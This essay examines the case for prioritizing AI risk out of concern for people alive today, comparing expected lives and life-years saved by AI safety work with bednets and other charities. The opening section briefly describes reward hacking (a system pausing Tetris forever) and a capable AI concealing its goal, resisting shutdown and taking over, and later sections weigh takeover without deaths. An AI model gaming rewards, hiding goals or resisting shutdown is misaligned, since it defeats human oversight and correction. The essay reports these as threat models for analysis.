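# The case for prioritizing AI risk without relying on longtermism

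## The argument and what it assumes

The case for prioritizing AI risk without relying on longtermism is that advanced artificial intelligence might kill you and the people you know within your lifetimes, and that this is reason enough to act now to make it less likely. Many philosophers and charitable funders who worry about AI give similar advice because of the vast number of people who might live in the centuries to come. The present-generation case rests only on the interests of people alive today.

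The danger is that developers could build a system that outperforms humans at most tasks and pursues goals nobody intended. Shulman and Thornley describe how this could happen in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Developers train a system by adjusting it until it scores well on a reward function, a rule that scores its outputs. Some systems have earned high scores in unintended ways. For example, one paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Developers can correct a weak system after such a failure. A far more capable system could learn that it is less likely to reach its goal if people switch it off, and could conceal that goal until AI systems together have enough power to defeat any human response. Competition increases the risk because the developer who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy.

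Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the most important one. The longtermist argument for reducing AI risk depends on the size of that future, which, as Greaves and Tarsney note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, could run to millions or billions of years. If humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting another billion years, with ten billion people living in each century, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion. An action that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves about 8,000 lives in expectation if only the 8 billion people alive today count, and about 100 million if future people count as well. Shulman and Thornley object to basing policy on the larger number because many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss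 if future generations never existed, and because a government that accepted it would have to impose extreme burdens on living citizens for tiny reductions in risk.

### Four premises

The present-generation case needs only a modest moral assumption, that it is bad for living people to die early. The rest of the work falls to four premises about the world:

1. There is a real probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity.
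2. The catastrophe could come soon enough to strike people who are alive now.
3. People can lower that probability by acting, for example through technical research or regulation.
4. The cost of lowering it compares well with the cost of other ways of saving lives.

No catastrophe of this size has ever happened, so the probability in premise 1 has to come from forecasts rather than historical frequencies. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI causes human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley call such estimates more speculative than those for nuclear war or pandemics, since human-level AI did not yet exist when they wrote. They also point out that the argument can hold even if the estimates are far off, because it often requires only that the risk exceed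 some low value.

The present-generation case depends far more on Premise 2 than the longtermist argument does. If AI able to kill billions arrived only in 2150, the present-generation case would lose almost all its force, while the longtermist argument would lose little. A delay of a few decades can also weaken the present-generation case. *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) cites a study in which people discounted lives saved 20 years later at 25% a year. At that rate, a life saved in 20 years counts for about one eighty-seventh of a life saved today. Someone with those preferences would give little weight to a catastrophe in the 2040s, even one that killed people now in primary school.

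Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook, because a large danger seems like reason enough to spend money on it. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of an early book on catastrophic risk, points out that if no available measure can reduce the probability of a catastrophe, the best amount to spend on reducing it is zero. The evidence for this premise is also thin. Shulman and Thornley suppose that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cut the risk over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9%. They defend that figure as a plausible judgement, but no one has measured the effect. Some people who work on AI risk doubt that most safety research reduces the danger at all.

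### Spending more, and spending on this first

Premise 4 requires a comparison, and the result depends heavily on the benchmark. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life (what people pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by the size of that risk) was $11.8 million for 2021. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2022) estimated that highly effective charities could save 7,000 lives for $30 million, or about $4,300 each. A programme that saved lives for $1 million each would be well worth funding by the department's figure, but it would save far fewer lives than the same money given to those charities.

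For this reason, the present-generation case can support two conclusions that need different evidence. The first is that society should spend much more on reducing AI risk than it does, which requires showing that the benefits exceed the costs at the values governments already put on their citizens' lives. The second is that AI risk is the top priority, the best use of the next dollar or career. This requires comparing it with every serious alternative, including cheap ways of preventing malaria and, for people who give weight to animals, campaigns against factory farming.

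Longtermists have a short argument for the stronger conclusion that reducing AI risk deserves priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future drive the evaluation of the best options when a society spends money that isn't restricted to one cause, and when an individual gives money or chooses a career. Without an appeal to the far future, priority has to be argued for case by case. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden accept that many measures against global risks are likely to pass a standard cost-benefit test. They treat the claim that preventing extinction deserves special priority as a further one, usually made on the assumption that future welfare counts as much as present welfare.

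William MacAskill, the philosopher who has done most to popularise longtermism, wrote in a reply to Alexander that a sane world would do far better on global catastrophic risk even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But when asked whether people who ignore the far future would agree with longtermists about what is best to do, he answered "maybe" and added that he did not think so.

### Who counts as present

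"The present generation" can mean several groups of people, and the choice changes the sums.

The narrowest group is the people alive today. It is the natural choice for an argument that appeals to a reader's own survival, but it makes prevention less valuable the later the catastrophe would occur, because more of today's people would already have died of other causes. A wider group is everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes. A child born in 2030 and killed in 2040 does not exist today, but her death would be as bad for her as anyone else's would be for them. The difference between the groups is modest over short periods. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a global catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. Over fifty years, the difference would be very large.

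The wider group fits what philosophers call a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create future people is no loss in itself. Someone who holds this view can count a child born in 2030, provided that she will exist whatever policy a government adopts, without counting the trillions who would never exist if humanity died out. The present-generation case does not need the person-affecting view, though. A longtermist can accept all the premises of the case and still think it leaves out most of what is at stake.

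Most people who reject longtermism still care about their grandchildren, so a third option is to count the next few generations at a discount. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses discount rates of 2% and 3% a year. At 2%, a benefit a century from now keeps about a seventh of its value, while one a thousand years from now keeps roughly one part in 400 million. This rate gives real weight to people born in this century and the next and almost none to the distant future, so it makes extinction worse than the deaths of the living alone by a moderate multiple, not an astronomical one.

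### Extinction, mass death and loss of control

Writers on AI risk often use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the category also includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopian futures. Shulman and Thornley instead use "global catastrophe" to mean an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not the survivors rebuild.

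For people alive today, the difference between extinction and near-extinction is small. Alexandrie and Eden start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a world without catastrophe, one in which 99% of people die, and one in which everybody dies. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% catastrophe kills 7.92 billion, and extinction kills 80 million more. The forum summary *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* explains that the step from no catastrophe to 99% dead is by far the larger one if only the present generation counts. Parfit argued that when all generations count equally, the step from 99% dead to extinction matters most, because it also prevents all future generations from existing.

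The present-generation case therefore applies to many disasters that are not existential. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 and the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. Someone who cares about people alive today has reason to focus mainly on the 5% risk.

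With AI, an existential catastrophe might involve few or no deaths, because AI systems could permanently take control of the world's institutions and leave most people alive. The 5% in the survey of machine learning researchers combines extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell from it how much of the feared outcome is death. The same problem affects Shulman and Thornley's estimate, which adds Ord's 10% existential risk from AI over the next century to a total for events that kill at least 5 billion people. That step is sound only if nearly all AI existential catastrophes would kill on that scale, and they do not argue for that assumption. People who lost control of their future but not their lives would still have suffered a great wrong, perhaps a worse one than many deaths. But the sums that governments use to value small reductions in the risk of death do not cover that wrong,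 and the present-generation case is usually about being killed.

### From Posner to the present

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, came close to the argument in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to Parson, Posner divided society's yearly spending on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right, and if the real probability is much higher, society should spend more. He applied this method to an asteroid two kilometres wide that would kill 1.5 billion people. At $2 million a life, the loss is $3 quadrillion. With about $4 million a year going to asteroid defence, the implied probability is around 1 in 800 million, but the estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000.

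That calculation includes no future generations. For a larger asteroid that would end humanity, though, Posner doubled the 6 billion deaths to allow for future lives not lived, which amounts to counting one more generation of the same size. Parson found the conclusion about asteroids persuasive but the general method poorly developed, partly because it leaves out how much risk each extra dollar would remove. Posner also set aside superintelligent machines, arguing that they would take decades of scientific advance to become a real threat.

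Jason Matheny's 2007 study of the cost of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts counted future generations, as longtermists do. Shulman and Thornley use it as an example of a practice they oppose, which is calculating cost-effectiveness on longtermist assumptions and then judging it by the thresholds of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If governments funded everything that passed this test, most citizens would find the spending unacceptable.

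Baum, who accepts the longtermist argument himself, concluded in 2015 that little practical work on catastrophic threats depends on it. Most of the useful actions either prevent disasters that could happen soon or bring unrelated benefits, and he placed AI among the dangers that belong only to the near future. He allowed some exceptions, mostly actions that require sacrifices. For example, giving up a dangerous technology altogether would also mean giving up its benefits, and he thought that appeals to the far future might sometimes be the only way to justify doing so.

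The argument took its current, blunter form in 2022, in essays on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. In his essay, posted on 6 April, Alexander cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052, and told readers under about 50 that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". He thought that starting with the moral standing of people in the year 30,000 was a poor way to raise the alarm, because it invited an argument about philosophy when the listener's real doubt was whether the danger existed.

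He also argued that longtermism seldom changes what one should do. To find a case where longtermists and others would disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and preventing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores future generations, while a longtermist would strongly prefer to prevent the war. He thought real choices almost never look like that. But he made the poverty option certain to make the arithmetic easy, and comparisons with actual charities are much less simple.

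Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, made a similar case in the same year with explicit thresholds. He argued that at least a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction within one's lifetime, or at least a 0.1% chance of an engineered or natural pandemic doing so, is enough to justify a career spent reducing the danger. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20%. Nanda is sceptical of the moral theories that usually support longtermism and has some sympathy for person-affecting views, but he thought these disagreements made almost no difference to his work. He granted that someone could accept his numbers and still reasonably consider global poverty or factory farming the bigger problem. He therefore claims that the work is well worth doing, without claiming that it is the top priority.

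MacAskill's reply to Alexander contains the most searching criticism of the new pitch. He warned that people who join a cause for fear of their own deaths may leave it when the facts change. If AI progress slowed, they would move on to other things. If they came to think the risk was small, they might push for faster development because a well-behaved AI could do so much for them personally. He also doubted that the pitch was more persuasive than longtermism. In message tests he cited, the public responded about equally well to appeals to existential risk and to longtermism, and AI ranked last among about ten risks when researchers asked how much the government should prepare for each.

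Both appeals remain in use. In a 2023 *Time* article quoted in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which also appeals to concern for people alive today. An Australian minister made the older appeal in a speech of 21 May 2026, published by the Australian Treasury (2026). The speech was about extinction in general and cited an estimate of a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived. The minister said extinction would mean more than the loss of those alive today, because it would also prevent every life that might have followed.

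## Expected lives saved and the cost of saving one

Comparing an AI safety project with other ways of saving lives requires an estimate of how many deaths the project prevents on average. Expected lives saved is the number of people at risk, times the share of them an AI catastrophe would kill, times the amount by which the project reduces the catastrophe's probability. The cost per life saved is the money spent divided by expected lives saved.

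About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Suppose a project lowers the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, from 5% to 4.99%. Extinction would kill everyone, so the project saves 8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 lives in expectation. That works out to about $120 per life if the project costs $100 million, or about $1,200 if it costs $1 billion. The 820,000 is an average over a 1 in 10,000 chance that the project saves everyone and a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that it saves no one.

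The share of people killed has a fairly small effect on the cost per life. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, the threshold Shulman and Thornley use, kills about 61% of the population. The same 0.01-percentage-point cut in risk then saves 500,000 lives in expectation, at $200 to $2,000 each. The price of the cut is far less certain, and published estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

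### Where the price comes from

The range of $100 million to $1 billion comes from a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021). A user called Linch asked how much the movement should pay to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, and gave a provisional answer. Linch would fund projects at about $100 million per 0.01 points if the estimate of their effect was "resilient", and at about $300 million if they were urgent. Linch leaned weakly against funding at $1 billion and opposed it at prices far above $10 billion.

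These figures describe what a funder should be willing to pay, and they don't show that any project achieves that much for the money. Linch worked backwards from one unnamed project that people had recently come to consider worth funding, then adjusted for personal optimism about the project and for the money likely to flow into the movement. In September 2022 Linch called the numbers "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust", saw more reasons to raise the price than to lower it, and worried that other people would base large decisions on them. The figure of $120 to $1,200 a life therefore depends on there being projects that meet Linch's bar.

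Some of the other answers in the thread can't be used to estimate the cost of saving a life, because they start from an assumed cost. One respondent multiplied 7 billion people by 0.0001 and by $5,000, roughly the cost of saving a life through the best health charities, and got $3.5 billion. Dividing that by the 700,000 lives returns the original $5,000. Another respondent assumed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, do 10 to 100 times as much good as grants for global health. This respondent got $34 million to $340 million per 0.01 percentage points, but warned that this was the wrong way to find the answer.

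Two answers came closer to estimating the effect of spending a bit more or a bit less, which is what a donor needs to know, though both are guesses. One respondent first guessed that $50 million, spent well, would cut the risk by 0.01 points. The respondent then imagined the field losing that money in return for the same cut, and lowered the guess to $25 million because losing $50 million seemed worse. Another put the movement's money at $50 billion and guessed that losing $2 billion of it would raise the risk over the next century from 10% to 10.13%, which works out to about $154 million per 0.01 points.

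*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which the charity research group SoGive commissioned, explains that the answers differ so much because people may be asking what preventing the deaths is worth, at what price the work would match health charities, or how cheaply the best available projects can cut the risk. It compares this to buying headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to its author in productivity and mental health, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Only the price of the best available projects shows what saving a life actually costs.

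An interview with Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a much higher price than Linch's, $20 billion per 0.01 percentage points, which implies about $24,000 a life. Cotra meant it as a conservative lower bound on how much good the funder's money could do. She based it on research into faster responses to new pathogens, and thought that work on AI risk did better.

### Estimates for AI safety work

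The *Thresholds* post also modelled technical AI safety research. It used guesses that the whole field had so far reduced existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, and that 300 to 10,000 people had worked in it for three to seven years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each. Dividing the cost by the reduction gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01 points of risk reduction, with a median of about $27 million, or $33 a life. The guess about the reduction affects the result most. The bottom of its range rests on a judgement that the field's effect was "not completely insignificant", and the top on ruling out anything as high as 5%.

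Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, built a software tool that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. According to the *Thresholds* post, its default inputs for an existential risk project include a 0.6% reduction in risk at a cost of $8 billion to $20 billion. If that means 0.6 percentage points, each reduction of 0.01 percentage points costs about $130 million to $330 million. The post gives $1.6 million to $4 million, which doesn't follow from those inputs.

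Other estimates measure the impact of one person's career. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. It assumes that AI risk is above 20%. In its simplest model, expanding the field from 350 to 10,000 people reduces the risk linearly by 10 percentage points, so each extra career averts about 10 microdooms, or saves 82,000 lives in expectation.

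*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Its author, a first-year university student, tried to choose cautious inputs for a new researcher with 3.6 working years before human-level AI arrives. The paper values that researcher's work as equal to donating $13.6 million to health charities that save a life for $4,000, or about 3,400 lives. This estimate counts 90 billion people, most of them in future generations. Counting only the 8 billion alive today lowers it to about 300 lives, or roughly $800 to $1,800 per life at the salaries in the *Thresholds* post.

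The student's calculation also used a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe and wrongly attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was 25%. A member of the group pointed this out, and in May 2026 the student added a correction but left the calculation unchanged, endorsing it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% instead would multiply the estimated lives saved by about 33.

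The table shows the cost per life that each price implies if the catastrophe kills all 8.2 billion people.

| Estimate | Price of a 0.01-point cut | Cost per life | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linch's funding bar | $100 million to $1 billion | $120 to $1,200 | Judgement about what to fund |
| Effect of losing $2 billion | $154 million | $190 | Judgement about marginal spending |
| Cotra's floor | $20 billion | $24,000 | Analysis of pathogen research |
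| AI safety field so far (median) | $27 million | $33 | Model with guessed inputs |
| Default inputs in the comparison tool | $130 million to $330 million | $160 to $410 | Model with adjustable inputs |
| One new researcher, 3.6 years | $700 million to $1.5 billion | $800 to $1,800 | Model with guessed inputs |

None of these estimates is based on a measured fall in the risk, though people can measure a programme's more immediate results. The most detailed models of those results are in the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. They count research-years, adjusted for the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. By this measure, stipends for undergraduate researchers produced 340 adjusted research-years per $1 million, while a fellowship for high school students produced 4.7. Even these figures are based mainly on staff judgement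 and surveys of practitioners. They also don't give a cost per life, because the models don't include how much a research-year lowers the risk.

Large funders may have better estimates that they keep private. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a forum post named after an evaluator of health charities, includes the argument that Open Philanthropy and Longview gain little by publishing their analyses, because they will get funding anyway and publishing exposes them to criticism. In April 2026, someone at the funding platform Manifund replied that the platform had published one cost-effectiveness analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and was not working on any others.

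### How the calculations go wrong

The most basic mistake is to confuse a relative reduction in risk with an absolute one. The expected-lives formula needs the absolute figure. If the risk is 10%, a 5% relative cut lowers it to 9.5%, an absolute cut of 0.5 percentage points that saves 41 million lives in expectation. If the risk is 1%, the same relative cut saves 4.1 million. The two are easily mixed up in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, which gives the field a 50% chance of a "5% reduction in risk" and concludes that researchers save a life for every five minutes of work. The calculation never multiplies by the original risk, so it treats the 5% as percentage points. If the 5% is instead a relative cut to a 10% risk, saving a life would take about 50 minutes.

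That estimate also divides the effect of the whole field by the number of people in it, which gives the average researcher's impact. Someone deciding whether to join needs to know the effect of one more researcher, which is usually smaller because the first people in a field take the best opportunities. The *Microdooms* post includes a model with diminishing returns, in which the field cuts the risk by 20 percentage points when it reaches 100,000 people. In that model, the 351st person averts about 49 microdooms, while the first 350 averted an average of about 290 each. Using the average would therefore overstate the newcomer's impact nearly sixfold.

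Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) contained the same error until a reader pointed it out and Taylor added a correction. The reader suggested spreading the risk reduction over successive doublings of total research effort, for example 5–10% of the remaining risk per doubling. The student who wrote the 2026 estimate used 5% per doubling from that comment because they had found no better evidence. Another reader of Taylor's post objected that returns might not diminish at all, because a team of the right people could succeed where the same people working separately would fail.

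Even an estimate of the next researcher's effect is too high if someone else would have done the work anyway. The Center for AI Safety therefore estimates participants' research with and without each programme and counts only the difference. In its introductory example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates who would otherwise work on irrelevant topics, and the programme produces 11.6 research-years. If half of the students would have gone into safety research anyway, the benefit would halve and the cost per life would double. The student's 2026 estimate credits a new researcher with 30% of their work, which the author calls a judgement call. The share probably varies by field. *When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that highly theoretical work might not happen otherwise, while experimental work has a smaller counterfactual impact.

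When the size of the risk reduction is uncertain, the cost of saving a life should be calculated by dividing the project's cost by the average number of lives it would save. Suppose a $100 million project is equally likely to cut the risk by 0.02 percentage points, saving 1.64 million lives at $61 each, or by 0.0002 percentage points, saving 16,400 lives at about $6,100 each. It saves 828,200 lives on average, so the correct figure is $121 a life. Averaging the two costs per life instead gives about $3,100, which is far too high.

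When the uncertainty is wide, averaging the cost of a given risk reduction can greatly overstate the cost of saving a life. In the *Thresholds* model of AI safety research, the average cost of cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points is $94 billion, or about $114,000 a life, because the cost is huge in the few cases where the research barely reduces the risk. Averaging the reduction that each $1 million buys gives about $9 a life instead. For someone who wants to save the most lives in expectation, $9 is the correct summary of that model. But it depends heavily on the model's most optimistic cases, so a donor who doubts that the field could have reduced the risk by anything like 2 percentage points should not rely on it.

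Finally, a project can make the catastrophe more likely. Safety research can make AI systems more useful and so speed up their deployment, and if safety is very hard, developers may deploy systems that only seem safe. *Thresholds* points out that people from the rationality community, which overlaps with the AI safety field, helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A reader of the student's 2026 post argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise, and called this the calculation's biggest omission.

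A calculation can account for possible harm by subtracting the expected harm from the expected benefit. In a comment on that post, another reader reported that Rethink Priorities' tool assumes by default that a small AI safety project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and that if it does have an effect, the effect is good 70% of the time. Suppose a bad effect raises the risk by 30% as much as a good one lowers it. The expected reduction in risk is then about 13% smaller than if one ignored the harm. If the bad effect is as large as the good one, the reduction is 43% smaller. If harm is also more likely than benefit, the project is expected to cause more deaths than it prevents, so there is no cost per life saved to calculate.

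### When people survive but lose control

The formula counts only deaths, so it excludes outcomes in which AI systems take permanent control but leave everyone alive. Linch's question included such outcomes, because it covered any catastrophe in which intelligent life from Earth permanently loses more than half of its potential value. Treating Linch's entire 0.01-point reduction as a reduction in extinction risk therefore overstates the lives saved.

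One solution is to calculate each outcome separately. Suppose a project cuts the risk of AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, with half of the reduction in extinction risk and half in the risk of a takeover in which nobody dies. In expectation, the project saves 410,000 lives and spares 410,000 people from living under AI control. At Linch's prices, each life saved costs $240 to $2,400. Keeping the two numbers separate lets readers decide how much the second one matters.

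A single total requires choosing a weight for how bad losing control is compared with dying. At a weight of one fifth, the 410,000 people spared a loss of control count as 82,000 lives, and the total is 492,000. At a weight of one, the total is 820,000. Someone who expects survivors to suffer terribly could choose a weight above one. No evidence settles which weight is right, but the choice can change which projects look best. For example, a safeguard might cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points but raise the risk of a takeover without deaths by the same amount. If only deaths count, it saves 820,000 lives. At a weight of one fifth, it is worth 656,000 lives, and at a weight of one, its net benefit is zero.

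## Lost years of life, and the chance of much longer lives

Counting lives gives every death the same weight, even though a child who dies at two loses perhaps seventy years and a man who dies at ninety loses two or three. Many philosophers think death is bad for the person who dies mainly because of the good life they would otherwise have had. Anyone who agrees has a reason to count life-years instead of lives.

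Counting years of life instead of lives weakens the case for work on AI risk. Most of the people whom bednets save from malaria are young children, whereas a catastrophe would kill people of every age. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley supposes that $4,500 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bednets, saves a child who lives another 70 years, or about $64 per life-year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the world population's average remaining life at 40 years, by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy at birth of about 73 and rounding. On these figures, a person killed in a catastrophe loses a little over half as many years as a young child who dies of malaria.

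This weakens the present-generation case, but it seldom changes which project looks better. A cut of 0.01 percentage points in extinction risk saves 820,000 lives in expectation. It matches bednets at a cost of $3.7 billion if we count lives, or $2.1 billion if we count life-years. Only a project costing between those two figures would beat bednets on one count and lose on the other. Projects that meet Linch's funding bar of $100 million to $1 billion beat bednets on both counts, while a project at Cotra's $20 billion floor loses on both.

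Some philosophers also deny that the youngest victims lose the most. Jeff McMahan argues that how bad a death is depends partly on how strongly the person who dies is psychologically connected to the life they would have led. A baby is only weakly connected to that life, so on his view it is worse for a 20-year-old to die than for a baby. That moves the comparison back towards AI risk, since a catastrophe would mostly kill people old enough to have plans. People who agree with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies would discount both kinds of project.

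### Lewis's estimate

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis tested the common belief that extinction risk matters little unless it is good to create more happy people. His estimate covers extinction from any cause. He started with a population of 7.6 billion, a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose 32.5 years on average, for a total of 247 billion life-years.

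He then assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century, spread evenly, or 0.01% a year. He borrowed an assumption from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's study of biotechnology risk, that a project costing $1 billion every year would lower the century's risk by 1% of its value, from 1% to 0.99%. In any one year, the money would cut the risk from 0.01% to 0.0099%, or by one in a million. One millionth of 247 billion life-years is 247,000, which comes to about $4,000 per life-year.

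Lewis's own result is $9,200 per life-year (range $1,500 to $26,000), which he rounds to about $10,000 in his conclusion. In the comments under the post, he told one reader that his conclusion was $13,000, and another reader cited $9,600, so he seems to have revised the number after publishing.

All of these figures are above $4,000 because Lewis entered ranges instead of single numbers. On average, his ranges give a risk reduction of 1.3 in a million and about 330,000 life-years for each $1 billion, or about $3,000 per life-year. The $9,200 appears to be the average cost per life-year across many simulated cases. That average overstates the cost, as it did in the *Thresholds* model, so $3,000 better summarizes his assumptions.

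The $1 billion is also a yearly cost. If a single payment lowered the risk for the whole century, a life-year would cost about $40. One reader of the post misread the cost, got that figure, and then withdrew it.

Lewis thought his model had almost too many limitations to list. Adjusting the years for health would raise the cost, but probably by less than double, because doubling would imply that the average survivor is about as badly off as someone with major depression or blindness. The project would also look worse to someone who counts only people alive today if the risk is low now and higher later.

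He thought that reducing extinction risk was unlikely to be the best buy for someone with a person-affecting view, because its cost of about $10,000 per life-year compares badly with that of the best global health programmes. He still called it a good buy, and a better one than extra health spending in rich countries. He also thought it would not be "wildly outlandish" for someone with this view to rank it first if they believed that the risk was especially high or that cheaper ways of reducing it existed.

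Current figures give about a third more life-years per dollar. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* puts the population at about 8 billion at the start of 2023, and it is now about 8.2 billion. With 40 years left each, that makes 328 billion life-years. The simple version of Lewis's calculation then gives about $3,000 per life-year instead of $4,000, and his $9,200 becomes about $6,900. Most of the improvement comes from the longer remaining life. Lewis's 32.5 years was probably too low, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die in childhood, and an adult of 38 has already survived childhood. His mean age also looks high, since the world's median age is a little over 30.

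Even $3,000 is nearly 50 times the cost of a life-year from bednets. The figure is this high because Lewis assumed that a one-in-a-million cut in the risk would cost $1 billion. That is equivalent to $100 billion for 0.01 percentage points, which is 100 to 1,000 times Linch's funding bar. At Linch's prices, a life-year costs $3 to $30, less than half the cost through bednets. Lewis thought his inputs were cautious by the standards of people who work on existential risk, and that someone who got a very different answer would mostly be disagreeing with him about facts, not population ethics.

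### A small chance of a very long life

Lewis's calculation is based on ordinary lifespans, but advanced AI might lengthen them. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could speed up medical research enough to stop or reverse ageing. In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has a roughly 0.07% chance of dying in any given year. If medicine could hold everyone's risk at that level permanently, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

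Suppose that everyone who survives the arrival of advanced AI has a 10% chance of such a life, and otherwise lives another 40 years. On average, each person would live 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 more years, so a catastrophe would take 4.4 times as many years from them as it would without life extension. On the simple version of Lewis's calculation with today's population, the cost falls from about $3,000 to about $700 per life-year.

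The 10% is only an illustration. Each percentage point adds 13.6 expected years, so a 1% chance raises the total to about 54 years, a third more than 40. Bostrom (2003) thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%, given how badly people have forecast technology. The 1,400 years is uncertain too. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, get about 770 years from the death rate of Americans aged 30 to 31, 0.13% a year. With a 10% chance of 770 years, the total is 113 years, or 2.8 times 40. Neither estimate includes the risk of new wars or other catastrophes, which would matter a great deal over several centuries.

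The chance of much longer lives also makes bednets more valuable, because a child saved by a bednet this year might live to use the new medicine. If she has the same 10% chance, saving her preserves 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 203 expected years, or slightly fewer because AI might kill her first. That is 2.9 times the original 70, so the value of AI safety work relative to bednets rises by a factor of only about 1.5, not 4.4. The longer the possible lives, the less a person's current age matters, and the closer the comparison comes to a simple count of lives. A 0.01-point cut in extinction risk would now be as cost-effective as bednets if it cost about $3.2 billion, close to the $3.7 billion from counting lives.

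Life extension also gives one way to estimate how bad an AI takeover would be if people survived it. If the AI systems in charge never provided the new medicine, each survivor would lose a 10% chance of living 1,400 years and keep the ordinary 40. That is a loss of 136 of the 176 expected years, or 77% of the loss from dying. This estimate leaves out the wrong of losing control itself, and it depends on the guess that the AI systems would withhold the medicine.

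These gains apply to safety work that doesn't delay advanced AI, such as research done alongside AI development. When a measure postpones advanced AI, people who die of ordinary causes in the meantime lose their chance of a much longer life. The prospect of life extension therefore increases both the benefit and the harm of delay, a trade-off that Bostrom models in his 2026 paper. The factor of 4.4 alone doesn't show whether a pause is worthwhile.

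### Whether the distant years count in full

In the calculation above, a year in the thirtieth century counts as much as next year. Some people care less about benefits the further away they are, and even a small discount removes most of the effect. In Bostrom's formula, if a person has a constant yearly chance of death *m* and discounts the future at a yearly rate *ρ*, the discounted value of their remaining life is 1/(*m* + *ρ*) years. For an ordinary life *m* is 1/40, and for an extended one it is 1/1,400.

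| Yearly discount | Value of an ordinary life | Value of an extended life | Stake with a 10% chance | Multiple of an ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 1,400 years | 176 years | 4.4 |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 583 years | 93 years | 2.4 |
| 1% | 29 years | 93 years | 35 years | 1.23 |
| 3% | 18 years | 33 years | 20 years | 1.08 |

At a 3% discount rate, which Bostrom treats as medium, a 10% chance of living 1,400 years adds only 8% to the stakes. If each year of the extended life were also twice as good, it would add about 26%.

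Many people reject discounting within a life as mere impatience, but another reason to give distant years less weight is that the person living them may have little in common with the person alive now. On the traditional view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* finds in Plato and Lucretius, people have reason to care about a future person's experiences because that person will be them. On this view, if the woman alive in the year 3000 is you, her years count in full. They also count in full for people who think survival consists in keeping the same living brain.

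Derek Parfit argued that what matters is the psychological relation between a person now and a person later, rather than identity. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links, so a person can be continuous with a child whose experiences they have forgotten. According to Gustafsson and Kosonen, Parfit was not consistent about which of the two matters. A man of 1,000 who remembers nothing of his first century may count as a survivor of it if continuity matters, but hardly does if connectedness matters.

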